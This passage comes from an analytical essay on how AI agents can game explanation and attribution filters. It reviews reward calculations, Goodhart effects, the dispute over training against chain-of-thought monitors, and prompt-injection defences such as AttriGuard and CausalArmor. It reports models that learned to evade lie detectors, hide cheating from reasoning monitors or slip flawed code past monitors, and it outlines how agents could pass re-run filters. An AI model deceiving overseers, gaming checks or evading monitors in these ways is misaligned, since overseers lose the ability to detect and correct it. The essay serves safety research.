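The loan experiment is a harder case because using the forbidden feature, nationality, earns reward that the agent can't get any other way. With one point per correct decision, the agent averages 0.7 points by using cash flow (C) and 1 point by using nationality (G), so gaming is the better strategy unless h is at least 0.3. A more capable agent would face the same gap between C and G.

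Even an imperfect filter can change the result. If it blocks a share d of the gamed decisions, and a blocked decision earns nothing, gaming earns (1 − d)G − h. With h at 0.1, gaming the loan task stops being worthwhile once the filter blocks 20% of the gamed decisions. However, d isn't fixed, because training favours the gaming policies that the filter blocks least.

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes an experiment by the research organization FAR that found a threshold of this kind. FAR trained language models on data in which the labellers preferred deceptive answers if they didn't notice the deception, and added a lie detector to the labelling. With reinforcement learning and a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught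 more than about 80% of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. A better detector lowers the reward for lying, and the penalty raises h.

### When the better payoff doesn't decide

The inequality compares finished policies, but training has to find them first. If an honest policy and a gamed one earn the same reward, the reward does not favour the honest one. In the number puzzle from Fel and colleagues, ordinary training settled on using the forbidden file, although solving the puzzle honestly could earn as much reward. Whether Zhou and Tao's runs ended in honesty or cheating depended on little more than the random seed.

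Timing may explain some of this. Suppose an untrained agent cheats in 15% of its runs and always succeeds, and tries honestly in the other 85% but succeeds only half the time. Cheating gets a reward of 1 and honest attempts average 0.5, compared with an overall average of 0.575, so the first updates favour cheating. Even if the agent could eventually learn to succeed honestly every time, it may stop trying before it does. The relevant C is the average reward for honest attempts at that point in training, which early on can be far below its final value.

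Training can also fail to find a policy that games the monitor, even when that policy would earn more reward than complying. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), describes a typical order of events when a monitor's verdicts enter the reward. The model first gets caught cheating. With a little pressure it stops, and with a lot more it learns to fool the monitor, which earns more reward but is harder for training to find.

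### How selection finds a filter's errors

When many policies compete on a filter's score, some of the winners win because the score is wrong about them. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it with the model

M = Q + ξ

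where Q is the quality the designers care about, M is the measured score, and ξ is an error that is independent of Q. The outcome depends mostly on how often very large errors occur.

If Q and ξ both follow normal distributions with mean 0, and their variances are 1 and ε², then

E[Q | M = m] = m / (1 + ε²)

An option with a higher score is always better on average, though by less than the score suggests. Selection only makes the score less useful for ranking the options that remain. For the top share α of scores, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between score and quality shrinks roughly like

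1 / ( ε · √(2 ln(1/α)) )

which is very slow. If the correlation is 0.9 over all options, it is still 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top one in a million.

Now let Q lie evenly between 0 and 1, and let the errors follow a power law, with a density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum. Large errors are then much more common than under a normal distribution. With β = 5, an error twice as large is only 16 times rarer. Such distributions have the property that

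E[ξ | ξ ≥ x] = x + x / (β − 2)

so the larger the error an option needs in order to pass, the further it overshoots on average. An option of quality q passes a high bar m only if its error is at least m − q. The average score of the options of that quality that pass is

m + (m − q) / (β − 2)

Among options that pass, the average score falls as quality q rises. With β = 5 and a bar of 4, perfect options that pass average 5 and worthless ones average 5.33, so anyone who then picks the highest scores will tend to pick the worse options.

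Raising the threshold for approval at first improves the average quality of the options that pass, but raising it further brings that quality back down towards the average of all options. At a threshold of 4, a perfect option is about three times as likely to pass as a worthless one, but at a threshold of 100 it is only 4% more likely.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selection can backfire once the selected share drops below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is just under half of the options. With 0.99 it is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These limits assume that quality has a ceiling, so they don't always apply. When a few options are exceptionally good, selection can find them despite large errors. In one of the paper's examples without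 a ceiling, the harm appeared only when selecting about one option in four million. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls optimization benign when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

### Large errors make gaming cheap

Rare large errors also lower h, because they weaken the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A policy can then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model.

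Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally does something that earns an enormous reward. Suppose the starting model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises this probability to 1/t. The average reward rises by about 1 or more, because the policy gains at least t about once in every t attempts. The new policy's KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 at t = 1 million. If the starting probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require a divergence close to 1, however large t was.

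Kwa and colleagues checked two publicly available reward models for heavy-tailed scores, but the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a divergence of about 13. However, they tested reward models that rate answers, so attribution filters may have different errors.

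An explanation filter has some built-in protection when it gives a yes/no verdict or a share between 0% and 100%, because this limits what an agent can gain from any single error. A bonus without a ceiling lacks this protection. For example, the entropy bonus for the agents that divide radio capacity can grow without limit as the attribution concentrates on one feature. The ceiling also has to apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues warn that if only the average reward is capped, a model near the cap does best by reducing its KL penalty, which it can do by relying on rare, extreme scores.

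A filter with bounded scores can still have blind spots. Suppose a policy's real reliance on gender is 0.5, the limit is 0.05, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 1.2% of such policies pass, and lowering the limit to zero halves that. But suppose also that 1% of policies with this much reliance happen to always produce a reading of zero on the filter's artificial inputs. Lowering the limit doesn't block these policies, but it does block a larger number of honest ones. As with Wong and colleagues' monitors, average accuracy is a poor guide to such blind spots.

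Assuming that errors are independent of quality also makes a filter look better, because gaming policies are by definition ones it misjudges. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the worst options have the heaviest error tails, stricter selection can make the expected quality of the selected option fall without limit, even when the errors average zero at every level of quality.

Agents that influence their own future inputs may be especially prone to large errors. In a simulation from the same paper, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated this drift. Test scores and real performance had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, but the version with the highest test score had a real performance of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

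Less pressure makes such failures less likely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy with limited information about the true goal can still improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The theorem doesn't specify how constrained they must be for a particular filter.

### The dispute over training on explanations

Mowshowitz concludes that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it arrived at that output or on the technique they use to find out. Developers use that technique to detect misbehavior. If training rewards models when the technique finds no misbehavior, it will find none in honest models or in models that have learned to evade it, so developers can no longer use it to distinguish them.

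His main evidence is the OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues, which penalized coding agents for what a monitor found in their written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). At first the penalty produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than before. Hidden cheating appeared only later in training.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the main counter-argument, from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some stand-in for good behaviour, such as human ratings of a model's answers, and nobody concludes that using ratings is forbidden. Some requirements, such as acting for the right reasons, may also be much easier to state in terms of a model's internals. He therefore thinks researchers have to find out by experiment which signals are safe to train on.

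Bronson Schoen replies in the same essay that developers need a detector that played no part in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's reasoning and internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may just have become undetectable there too. Nanda answers that interpretability includes more than one tool, so nonlinear probes may still work if linear ones stop working. Fel and colleagues' experiments support this, at least for the models they tested, because refitted probes usually recovered the concept. Schoen also worries that companies will treat any useful technique as harmless until somebody proves otherwise, and thinks they should instead have to prove that it is harmless.

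In another reply, Josh Levy disputes what the OpenAI experiment shows. He points out that the monitor saw the agent's reasoning but not its tool calls or code edits. The agent only had to clean up its reasoning, so h was low. If the monitor had also seen the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheat in both places.

An Anthropic experiment in the same essay gives this some support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting monitors. The model learned to use its reasoning to get flaws past a monitor of the code or a monitor of the reasoning, but its reasoning no longer helped when both monitors were used together. Combining different signals can make gaming much harder, but each signal a developer uses in training leaves one fewer for checking the result.

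How the developer uses a signal matters too. The essay describes an example by Matt MacDermott in which only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a model's weights is enough to fool it. If developers add the test to the training objective, the misaligned models learn to pass as well, and the chance of ending up with an aligned one stays at about 10%. If they discard models that fail and try another method from the list, the chance for a model that passes is

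0.1 · 0.9 / (0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 50%

This advantage depends on developers not using the test to guide their search for a method. If they study each failure and adjust the next method until one passes, some of the pressure to game the test returns.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but defends a different design. It would separate an agent's beliefs from its desires, meaning how it values its plans. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs and feed into the reward, but the reward would change only the desires, so training would have no direct way to alter what the tool reads. Byrnes concedes in a footnote that if the agent already has a deceptive plan that the tool doesn't flag, and happens to try it, the reward will still make that plan more common. The design therefore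 removes one way of creating plans that game the tool, but still rewards the agent for using them. Current language models don't separate beliefs from desires this way, and nobody in the discussion knows how to make them do so.

In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI 177 Part 2 Wish You Were Here* discussed Goodfire's practice of scoring text with a frozen copy of the model. Mowshowitz calls this better than scoring the model in training, but expects that with enough pressure the model would learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. A reader replies that this is true of any system that grades a model's answers. Both are right, since freezing the copy helps preserve the probe as a check but doesn't stop the model from exploiting the probe's errors.

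I think the two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound, since most participants want some checks that are never used in training. They disagree mainly about whether those checks would fail independently of the ones used in training. The experiments so far are too small to settle that for the largest models.

### Pressure by accident

A developer may train on explanations by accident, even after deciding not to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) discusses errors that Anthropic had disclosed. In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the reward system had access to the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training.

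Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger fault. It affected 8% of samples, so reading 100 random samples of what the reward system received would almost certainly have turned up a case, with only about a 0.02% chance of missing it. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing the smaller fault. A more sensitive check is to change only the reasoning in a recorded run and see whether the reward changes.

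The direct damage is uncertain. Anthropic didn't rely much on the model's reasoning in its risk assessment. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that other parts of Claude's training did more than these accidents to make its reasoning uninformative. Redwood's main concern is that a company can wrongly believe it has kept a check out of training, and then trust the result.

OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it by building a system to scan past training runs. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that a general measure of how well the reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026), these findings removed about 80% of the concern that the accident had raised about deploying the models.

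The evidence does not rule out a small but harmful effect. Graders with access to the reasoning scored about 1.5% of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those runs, and the graders penalized it each time. This would affect only 15 runs in a million, too few to show up in either measurement. But frontier training is so large that this could still put more pressure on the model than most published experiments do, and the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer puts the probability of this general kind of suppression at perhaps 3%.

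Even when graders can't see a model's reasoning, training can still put some pressure on it to look safe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Second, because the answer follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

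An explanation filter can create accidental pressure even more directly if it runs during training. When the filter blocks a payment, the task fails and the agent loses the reward for completing it. The reward then depends on the filter's decisions, even though nobody added the filter's score to the reward. To avoid this, developers could train the agent in a simulation where the filter only records its decisions and the payments it would have blocked go through.

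## Filters that re-run the agent to test causes

Filter designers have studied one danger most for agents that read web pages and emails, which is that outsiders can hide commands in the text. Several filters from 2026 look for these commands by re-running the agent with part of its input removed or weakened. This counterfactual re-run tests one specific claim, so it avoids much of the ambiguity of an all-purpose attribution.

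### How AttriGuard checks a tool call

AttriGuard, which appeared in March 2026, checks every tool call before it runs. A simpler filter might ask the agent why it wants to make the call. But as *AttriGuard* points out, an agent that has already accepted a planted command can also invent a good reason for following it. The quantity the filter would ideally measure for a call c is

control effect = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

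Here p(c) is the probability of the call given everything the agent has read, and p₀(c) is its probability if the outside text still supplied facts but no longer steered the agent. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard runs the agent once more and checks whether it makes the call again.

The filter first rebuilds the agent's history, keeping the user's request and the agent's earlier actions unchanged. If the second run started from scratch, it might make harmless changes, such as reading files in a different order. After a few steps, the two runs would differ for reasons unrelated to planted commands.

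Next, a second language model rewrites the outside text so that it reads less like instructions. It turns anything that looks like code or a tool call into ordinary sentences, then turns orders into descriptions, so that an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending one. An optional third stage deletes claims that one action is necessary for another. The rewriting has to keep the facts, because a legitimate payment may need an account number from the text. It also can't target the sentences that caused a particular tool call, since finding those sentences is the problem the filter is meant to solve.

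The agent then chooses its next step from the rewritten history. If it makes the same call with the same details, the original call goes ahead. An agent rarely words an email the same way twice, so if it uses the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If it doesn't use the tool, the filter refuses the original call and returns an empty result with a warning to stick to the user's task.

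The developers tested the design by changing one part at a time, using GPT-4.1-mini and one kind of planted command.

| Version | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with two rewriting stages | 71% | 67% | 0% |
| One rewriting stage | 76% | 70% | 12% |
| Three rewriting stages | 68% | 67% | 0% |
| Only exact matches pass | 65% | 63% | 0% |
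| Agent always acts on the rewritten text | 62% | 54% | 0% |

The last row shows why AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking. Rewriting loses details that real actions need, so an agent that acts on the rewritten text makes more mistakes. But the differences in the first column are weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with 34 harmless tasks, so each task would count for about three percentage points.

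### The results, and where they stop

The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. AttriGuard cut attack success to 0% across four models and four fixed kinds of attack. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on average 17% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% against Llama 3.3. CaMeL, a system that plans its actions before reading any outside text, also cut attack success to 0%, but with Gemini it completed only 38% of harmless tasks, while AttriGuard completed 67%.

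The developers report that the filter reduced usefulness by about 3% and used about twice as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tasks took about three times as long. With Llama, usefulness on travel tasks fell by roughly 20%. These tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and every legitimate call has to pass the check. If each had a 99% chance of passing, all 18 would pass only 83% of the time.

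On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, average attack success stayed between 17% and 52%, depending on the model. With Llama it fell only from 44% to 38%. The developers explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even though the user's own instructions sometimes call for those tools. AttriGuard treats the user's instructions as trusted, so it allows those calls. The developers don't say how many such cases there were, which makes the remaining successes hard to interpret.

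The researchers also tested attacks adapted to each defence. The attacker knew how the defence worked, could see its decisions and had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With all three rewriting stages running, AttriGuard failed in 4 cases (6.6%) on Gemini 2.5 and 6 cases (9.8%) on Llama 3.3. On Gemini, three other defences failed in 29.5% to 82.0% of cases, although fixed attacks had succeeded against them in at most 5%. Raising the limit to 500 attempts didn't change AttriGuard's result. With only 61 cases, AttriGuard's true failure rate on Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

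In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the unwanted action could pass as a sensible step in the user's task. The outside text therefore needed almost no commands, so weakening them made no difference.

The defence that failed in 82.0% of cases was MELON, an earlier filter that re-runs the agent with the user's request hidden and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same call. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar weakness on newly generated attacks, which succeeded 20% of the time with MELON and 17.5% with no defence. None of the older benchmark attacks in that study succeeded even without a defence, because the underlying model was recent. A 0% success rate for familiar attacks may therefore be partly due to the model, not just the filter.

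### CausalArmor's comparison

CausalArmor, from February 2026, checks only privileged actions, such as sending messages or moving money. It measures the influence of the user's request and of each outside passage by leave-one-out removal. For an action Y that is |Y| tokens long, the influence of a part X is

Δ_X = [ log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X) ] / |Y|

The filter flags a passage S if

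Δ_S > Δ_U − m

where U is the user's request and m is a safety margin. By default m is 0, so the filter flags any passage that matters more than the request. A larger m is stricter.

Suppose a payment is 20 tokens long and has a log-probability of −2. This falls to −22 without the request and to −6 without a web page. Dividing each drop by the number of tokens gives an influence of 1 for the request and 0.2 for the page, so the payment passes. If the log-probability instead falls to −4 without the request and −32 without the page, the influences are 0.1 and 1.5, and the filter flags the page.

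After a flag, another language model removes instructions from the flagged passage, and the filter erases the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it. The agent then chooses again, so a flag doesn't block the action outright. The erased reasoning may already contain a justification for following the command. When it wasn't erased, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter on AgentDojo with three kinds of attack.

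| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter | Harmless tasks completed, no filter | Harmless tasks completed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% |

Harmless tasks took 22–30% longer. The two stronger models' completion rates on these tasks also fell by six to seven percentage points, although the paper describes utility as preserved. In a harder test, where an attacking model read the conversation and adapted to it, the filter reduced attack success on Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to under 4%.

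The paper also derives an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a run:

P(success) ≤ T · K · e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and K the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the user's intended action once the suspicious text is removed, and γ measures how far the cleaned text favours that action over a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is 0.23%. With β + γ = 3, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that β is positive, meaning that the agent would behave well without outside interference. That is reasonable for a third-party attack, but it excludes the possibility that the agent itself has learned to game the filter.

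### Influence without permission

Both filters treat influence from outside text as a sign that the user didn't authorize the action. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption. A user who asks for a transfer to Alice may give her account number or leave the agent to look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorized the same transfer either way, but in the second case it depends on outside text.

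They constructed 24 such pairs and rebuilt CausalArmor's score from the published description, because no code was available. Moving the needed detail from the request to the tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both scoring models. On average, this move shifted the score further than replacing the authorized action with an unauthorized one. A threshold lenient enough to flag no authorized actions would have caught only 25% of the unauthorized ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other. False alarms do less harm in CausalArmor than in a filter that refuses actions, since the agent gets to choose again from cleaned text, but they help explain why usefulness fell.

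AttriGuard did no better at separating the two kinds of action in these constructed cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The final judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions that reached it, compared with 66% of the authorized ones. However, 57.5% of all unauthorized actions passed without reaching the judge because the re-run agent had proposed exactly the same call, compared with 29.2% of authorized actions. The audit doesn't establish why the agent repeated the unauthorized calls, but it shows that an unauthorized call can pass the re-run even when nobody has trained the agent to pass.

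AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents carry out 14 natural tasks from start to finish. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the filter and 2.9% with it. These runs are better evidence about ordinary use than the constructed pairs, although the conflicting text was fixed rather than adapted to the filter.

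### Two sufficient causes

Sometimes an action has two causes, either of which would have been enough. If only one is removed, the agent still takes the action, just as the motion in the parliament example still passed when any one party withdrew.

Suppose two web pages each push an agent towards a payment. The payment has a probability of 0.9 if the agent reads either page or both, and 0.01 if it reads neither. Removing either page alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so CausalArmor measures each page's influence as zero. If removing the user's request lowers the probability only slightly, to 0.8, the request still counts as more influential than either page, and CausalArmor approves the payment. Removing both pages would have revealed their influence, because the probability would have fallen to 0.01.

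Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss influence that is spread over several passages, and suggest testing groups of passages in future. They expect this to be rare, because the attacks they studied usually depended on one decisive passage. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later filter that merges nearly identical passages before measuring their influence, which helps when the two causes are copies of each other. AttriGuard avoids this version of the problem by weakening all the outside text at once.

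Neither filter can catch a bad action that the user's request is enough to cause. For example, a travel assistant might have learned to favour one hotel chain, whatever the user would prefer. The user asks for a hotel, a web page happens to recommend the chain, and the assistant books it. If AttriGuard weakens the page, the assistant still makes the same booking, so AttriGuard approves it. If CausalArmor removes the request, the assistant has no reason to book anything, so the request appears to be the main cause and CausalArmor approves the booking too.

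The assistant's preference for the hotel chain is in its weights, and both filters vary only the text. Swapping the names of two otherwise identical hotels would expose the preference, but neither filter does this. Whether the assistant is gaming the filter depends on what the filter is for. If the filter only has to stop outsiders from giving orders, the assistant complies. If it has to ensure that actions serve the user, the assistant would be gaming it if training under the filter had pushed it towards this preference.

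### An agent trained to pass

In all the tests of the two filters, the adversary wrote text and the agent's weights stayed the same. The adapted attacks show how well AttriGuard resists a search over web pages and emails. They give little evidence of how well it would resist a search over policies, which can change how the agent responds to both the original and the rewritten text.

For example, suppose training rewards an agent for doing what web pages tell it to do, and AttriGuard refuses calls that the agent doesn't repeat in the re-run. The rewritten page still mentions the action, because the rewriting preserves the page's information. An agent that learned to treat a mention as an order would make the same call in both runs and pass, even though the page determined what it did. Rewritten text may also have a recognizable style, which would let an agent behave differently during checks,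 much as the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built recognized cut-up texts.

CausalArmor has a different weakness. Commercial models rarely provide the probabilities it needs, so a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, calculates them in the agent's place. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that influence scores are similar across models, with a correlation of 0.94 even when one model is ten times larger than the other. The stand-in probably reacts to a planted command as an ordinary agent would, but if training gave the agent an unusual reason for acting, the stand-in wouldn't share it. Like the frozen scoring models in the probe experiments, it can't show what the agent's own decision depended on.

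These are possibilities, not findings. Nobody appears to have trained an agent against either filter, so the premise of reach remains untested for both.

### What refusals teach

A refusal also gives the agent information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks for a salary record and is refused. The agent hasn't seen the record, but it may now infer that the record exists and could reveal this in a later message. Re-run filters don't test the refusal as a possible cause of that message. In AttriGuard, both runs include the refusal in their history, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

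Chinaei's alternative records each refusal and treats the next action as possibly influenced by it. This blocked the leak in a constructed scenario. But it can block harmless actions that merely follow a refusal, and miss an influence that shows up several steps later. Chinaei tested only three scenarios, each designed to isolate one feature of the system, so they don't show how often either error would occur.

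The agent's next action can matter more than the refusal itself. In the live runs by Ahad and colleagues, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized calls, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. It also blocked nine authorized calls, and in all nine cases the user never got the authorized result. The version they tested also had a fault that let the next batch of tool calls skip the usual check after some refusals. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which produced the unauthorized outcome. A small repair restored the checks.

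If refusals occur during training, their effect depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse agents whose chosen actions a supervisor may replace. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values the next state s′ after a reward r as

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where Q estimates future reward and γ, here, discounts it. The formula assumes that the agent will be free to take its best next action, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid situations in which the supervisor would intervene. A version of another algorithm, SARSA, learns from the actions that were actually carried out. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), it takes later interventions into account and tries to disable an off-switch. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring how such overrides work will generally cost an agent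 reward. Training that scores whole runs, as in the coding experiments, has no built-in reason to ignore them.

The cost of a refusal matters too. In the loan calculation, a blocked decision earned nothing. AttriGuard lets the agent continue, so an agent can try a bad action first and fall back on an honest one. If the bad action earns 1, the honest one earns 0.6, and the filter lets the bad action through with probability p, the average reward for trying it first is

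p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p

This exceeds 0.6 whenever p is above zero, so even a very good filter leaves the agent an incentive to make the attempt. At p = 5%, a penalty of just over 0.02 for each refusal would remove that incentive. But the penalty would also make the filter's verdict part of the reward, which adds to the pressure to game the filter.

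## Which filter designs hold up under optimization

Re-run filters are one way to leave less room for gaming. Other designs leave even less, keep optimization pressure away from the filter, or make people more likely to notice gaming. Some filters ignore the agent's reasons and judge only the action. Almost no one has trained an agent to pass any of these filters, so comparing them relies mostly on proofs and small experiments.

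### Queries that look real

The models that Slack and colleagues built could hide their bias because LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial records, which a detector inside the model can learn to recognize. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) proposes making the queries realistic. Its new versions of the two methods, gLIME and gSHAP, take their queries from a generator trained on real data so that the features of each record are consistent with one another.

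They tested these methods on biased models whose detectors had trained on the same generators, since a dishonest owner could use them too. With two of the three generators, gLIME exposed the sensitive feature considerably more often than LIME on the COMPAS and German credit data. With the third, it did worse than LIME. None of the generators helped much on the crime data, where many features are shares of a population that must add up to 1. The generators probably missed that constraint, which the detectors could learn. gSHAP was less robust than gLIME, perhaps because it still mixes generated values with the original ones.

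Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that even a few explanations that escape the deception would alert a regulator. This is less reassuring for an action filter, because every action with a deceptive explanation goes through before anybody is alerted.

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) keeps the artificial queries but multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On the COMPAS data, LIME held up until the hidden detector's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) reached about 0.7, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but more gradually. The combined score kept an accuracy above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined slowly. The researchers used detectors built against LIME or SHAP, not the combination, so they don't know how well it would resist an attack designed for it.

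Multiplying the scores is also wrong for some filters. If LIME gives race a score of 0.4 and SHAP gives it 0, the product is 0. A filter that requires race to contribute nothing would then approve the action, even though LIME had found the problem. Blocking the action whenever either score is too high would force a model to fool both methods.

Using realistic queries removes only one way to game the filter. In the hiring model from Létoffé and colleagues, every query was realistic, but SHAP still gave gender a misleading score of zero for everyone with a degree.

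### A game that exposes coded explanations

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) changes the model instead of the explanation method. A selector called Merlin receives the whole input and picks out a small part as the explanation. A classifier called Arthur then receives only that part, so it can't rely on anything outside the explanation.

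The weakness is that Merlin and Arthur can develop a code. Suppose they sort pictures of boats from pictures of islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show Arthur a patch of sea whenever there is a boat, and a patch of sky whenever there is an island. Arthur would always be right because he could infer the class from Merlin's choice of patch, even though neither patch is itself evidence for either class. Training the pair for accuracy can produce such a code without anybody planning it, since a code earns the same reward as an honest explanation.

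The remedy is a second selector, Morgana, who tries to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur doesn't know who sent a patch and may answer "don't know". If the picture shows a boat, Morgana sends the sky, and Arthur wrongly answers "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to stop drawing conclusions from sea and sky. Merlin can then get correct answers only by sending patches that distinguish the classes, such as a piece of the boat.

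Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about precision. Take a random picture and the part that Merlin picks from it. Precision is the average share of all pictures containing that part that belong to the same class. The sea-and-sky code has a precision of 0.5, and a part found only on boats has a precision of 1. Let ε_c be the highest error rate in either class when Merlin chooses the part, and ε_s the highest rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Then

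precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s / B), with k = κ / α

B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed with the parts that Merlin uses, and equals 1 if they succeed equally often.

κ covers an awkward property that some data sets have. Suppose one class has six pictures of a single fish, each a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class has six pictures of a single fruit and one picture with all six fish. Merlin can show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Each particular fish appears once in each class, so the precision is only 0.5. But Morgana can exploit the code in just two of the 14 pictures, so Arthur's error rates look low. Here κ is 6.

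With classes of equal size, ε_c at 5% and ε_s at 1%, the guaranteed precision is 0.94 if k is 1 and 0.85 if k is 10. If k is 100, it drops to 0.44, which is less than a pure code achieves, so it guarantees nothing. The error rates are easy to measure on test data, but nobody has a practical way to calculate κ for complex data. κ can't exceed the number of different parts of one input that Merlin could choose. α depends on Morgana's strength, so an auditor's Morgana would need at least as much computing power as the audited company's Merlin.

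One of their experiments comes close to testing gaming. They used census records with 12 features, trained the pair to accept only men, and let Merlin show Arthur one feature per person, with a penalty for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women. Arthur still accepted only men, although the explanations no longer mentioned sex.

The researchers then required Arthur to resist Morgana in at least 90% of cases. With the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing the sex feature, which a filter would have caught. With a heavier penalty, Merlin hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the discrimination had largely stopped. The bound alone does not guarantee this result, because it gives no guarantee at 90% resistance when κ is at its maximum of 12. Morgana therefore reduced the payoff from hiding the real reason as well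 as the room to do so, since hiding it now lowered accuracy.

Proxies remain a problem. The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records. When they left these fields in, Merlin could use them to communicate sex. Morgana can't prevent this because a word like "husband" is real evidence of sex.

This design would also be hard to apply to an agent. The theory covers two classes with one correct answer for each input, but an agent often has several acceptable actions. A payment may also depend on a request, an account number and an amount together. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the same game but uses concepts instead of raw parts of the input. This may help with complex images, but the method is still for classification.

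### Keeping a check that training never touched

The simplest way to protect the filter from optimization is to keep its score out of training. This removes the strongest pressure to game the filter, but developers can still use the score to select among finished versions of the agent, and the agent can still retry refused actions. Developers also lose a training signal that sometimes produced honest models.

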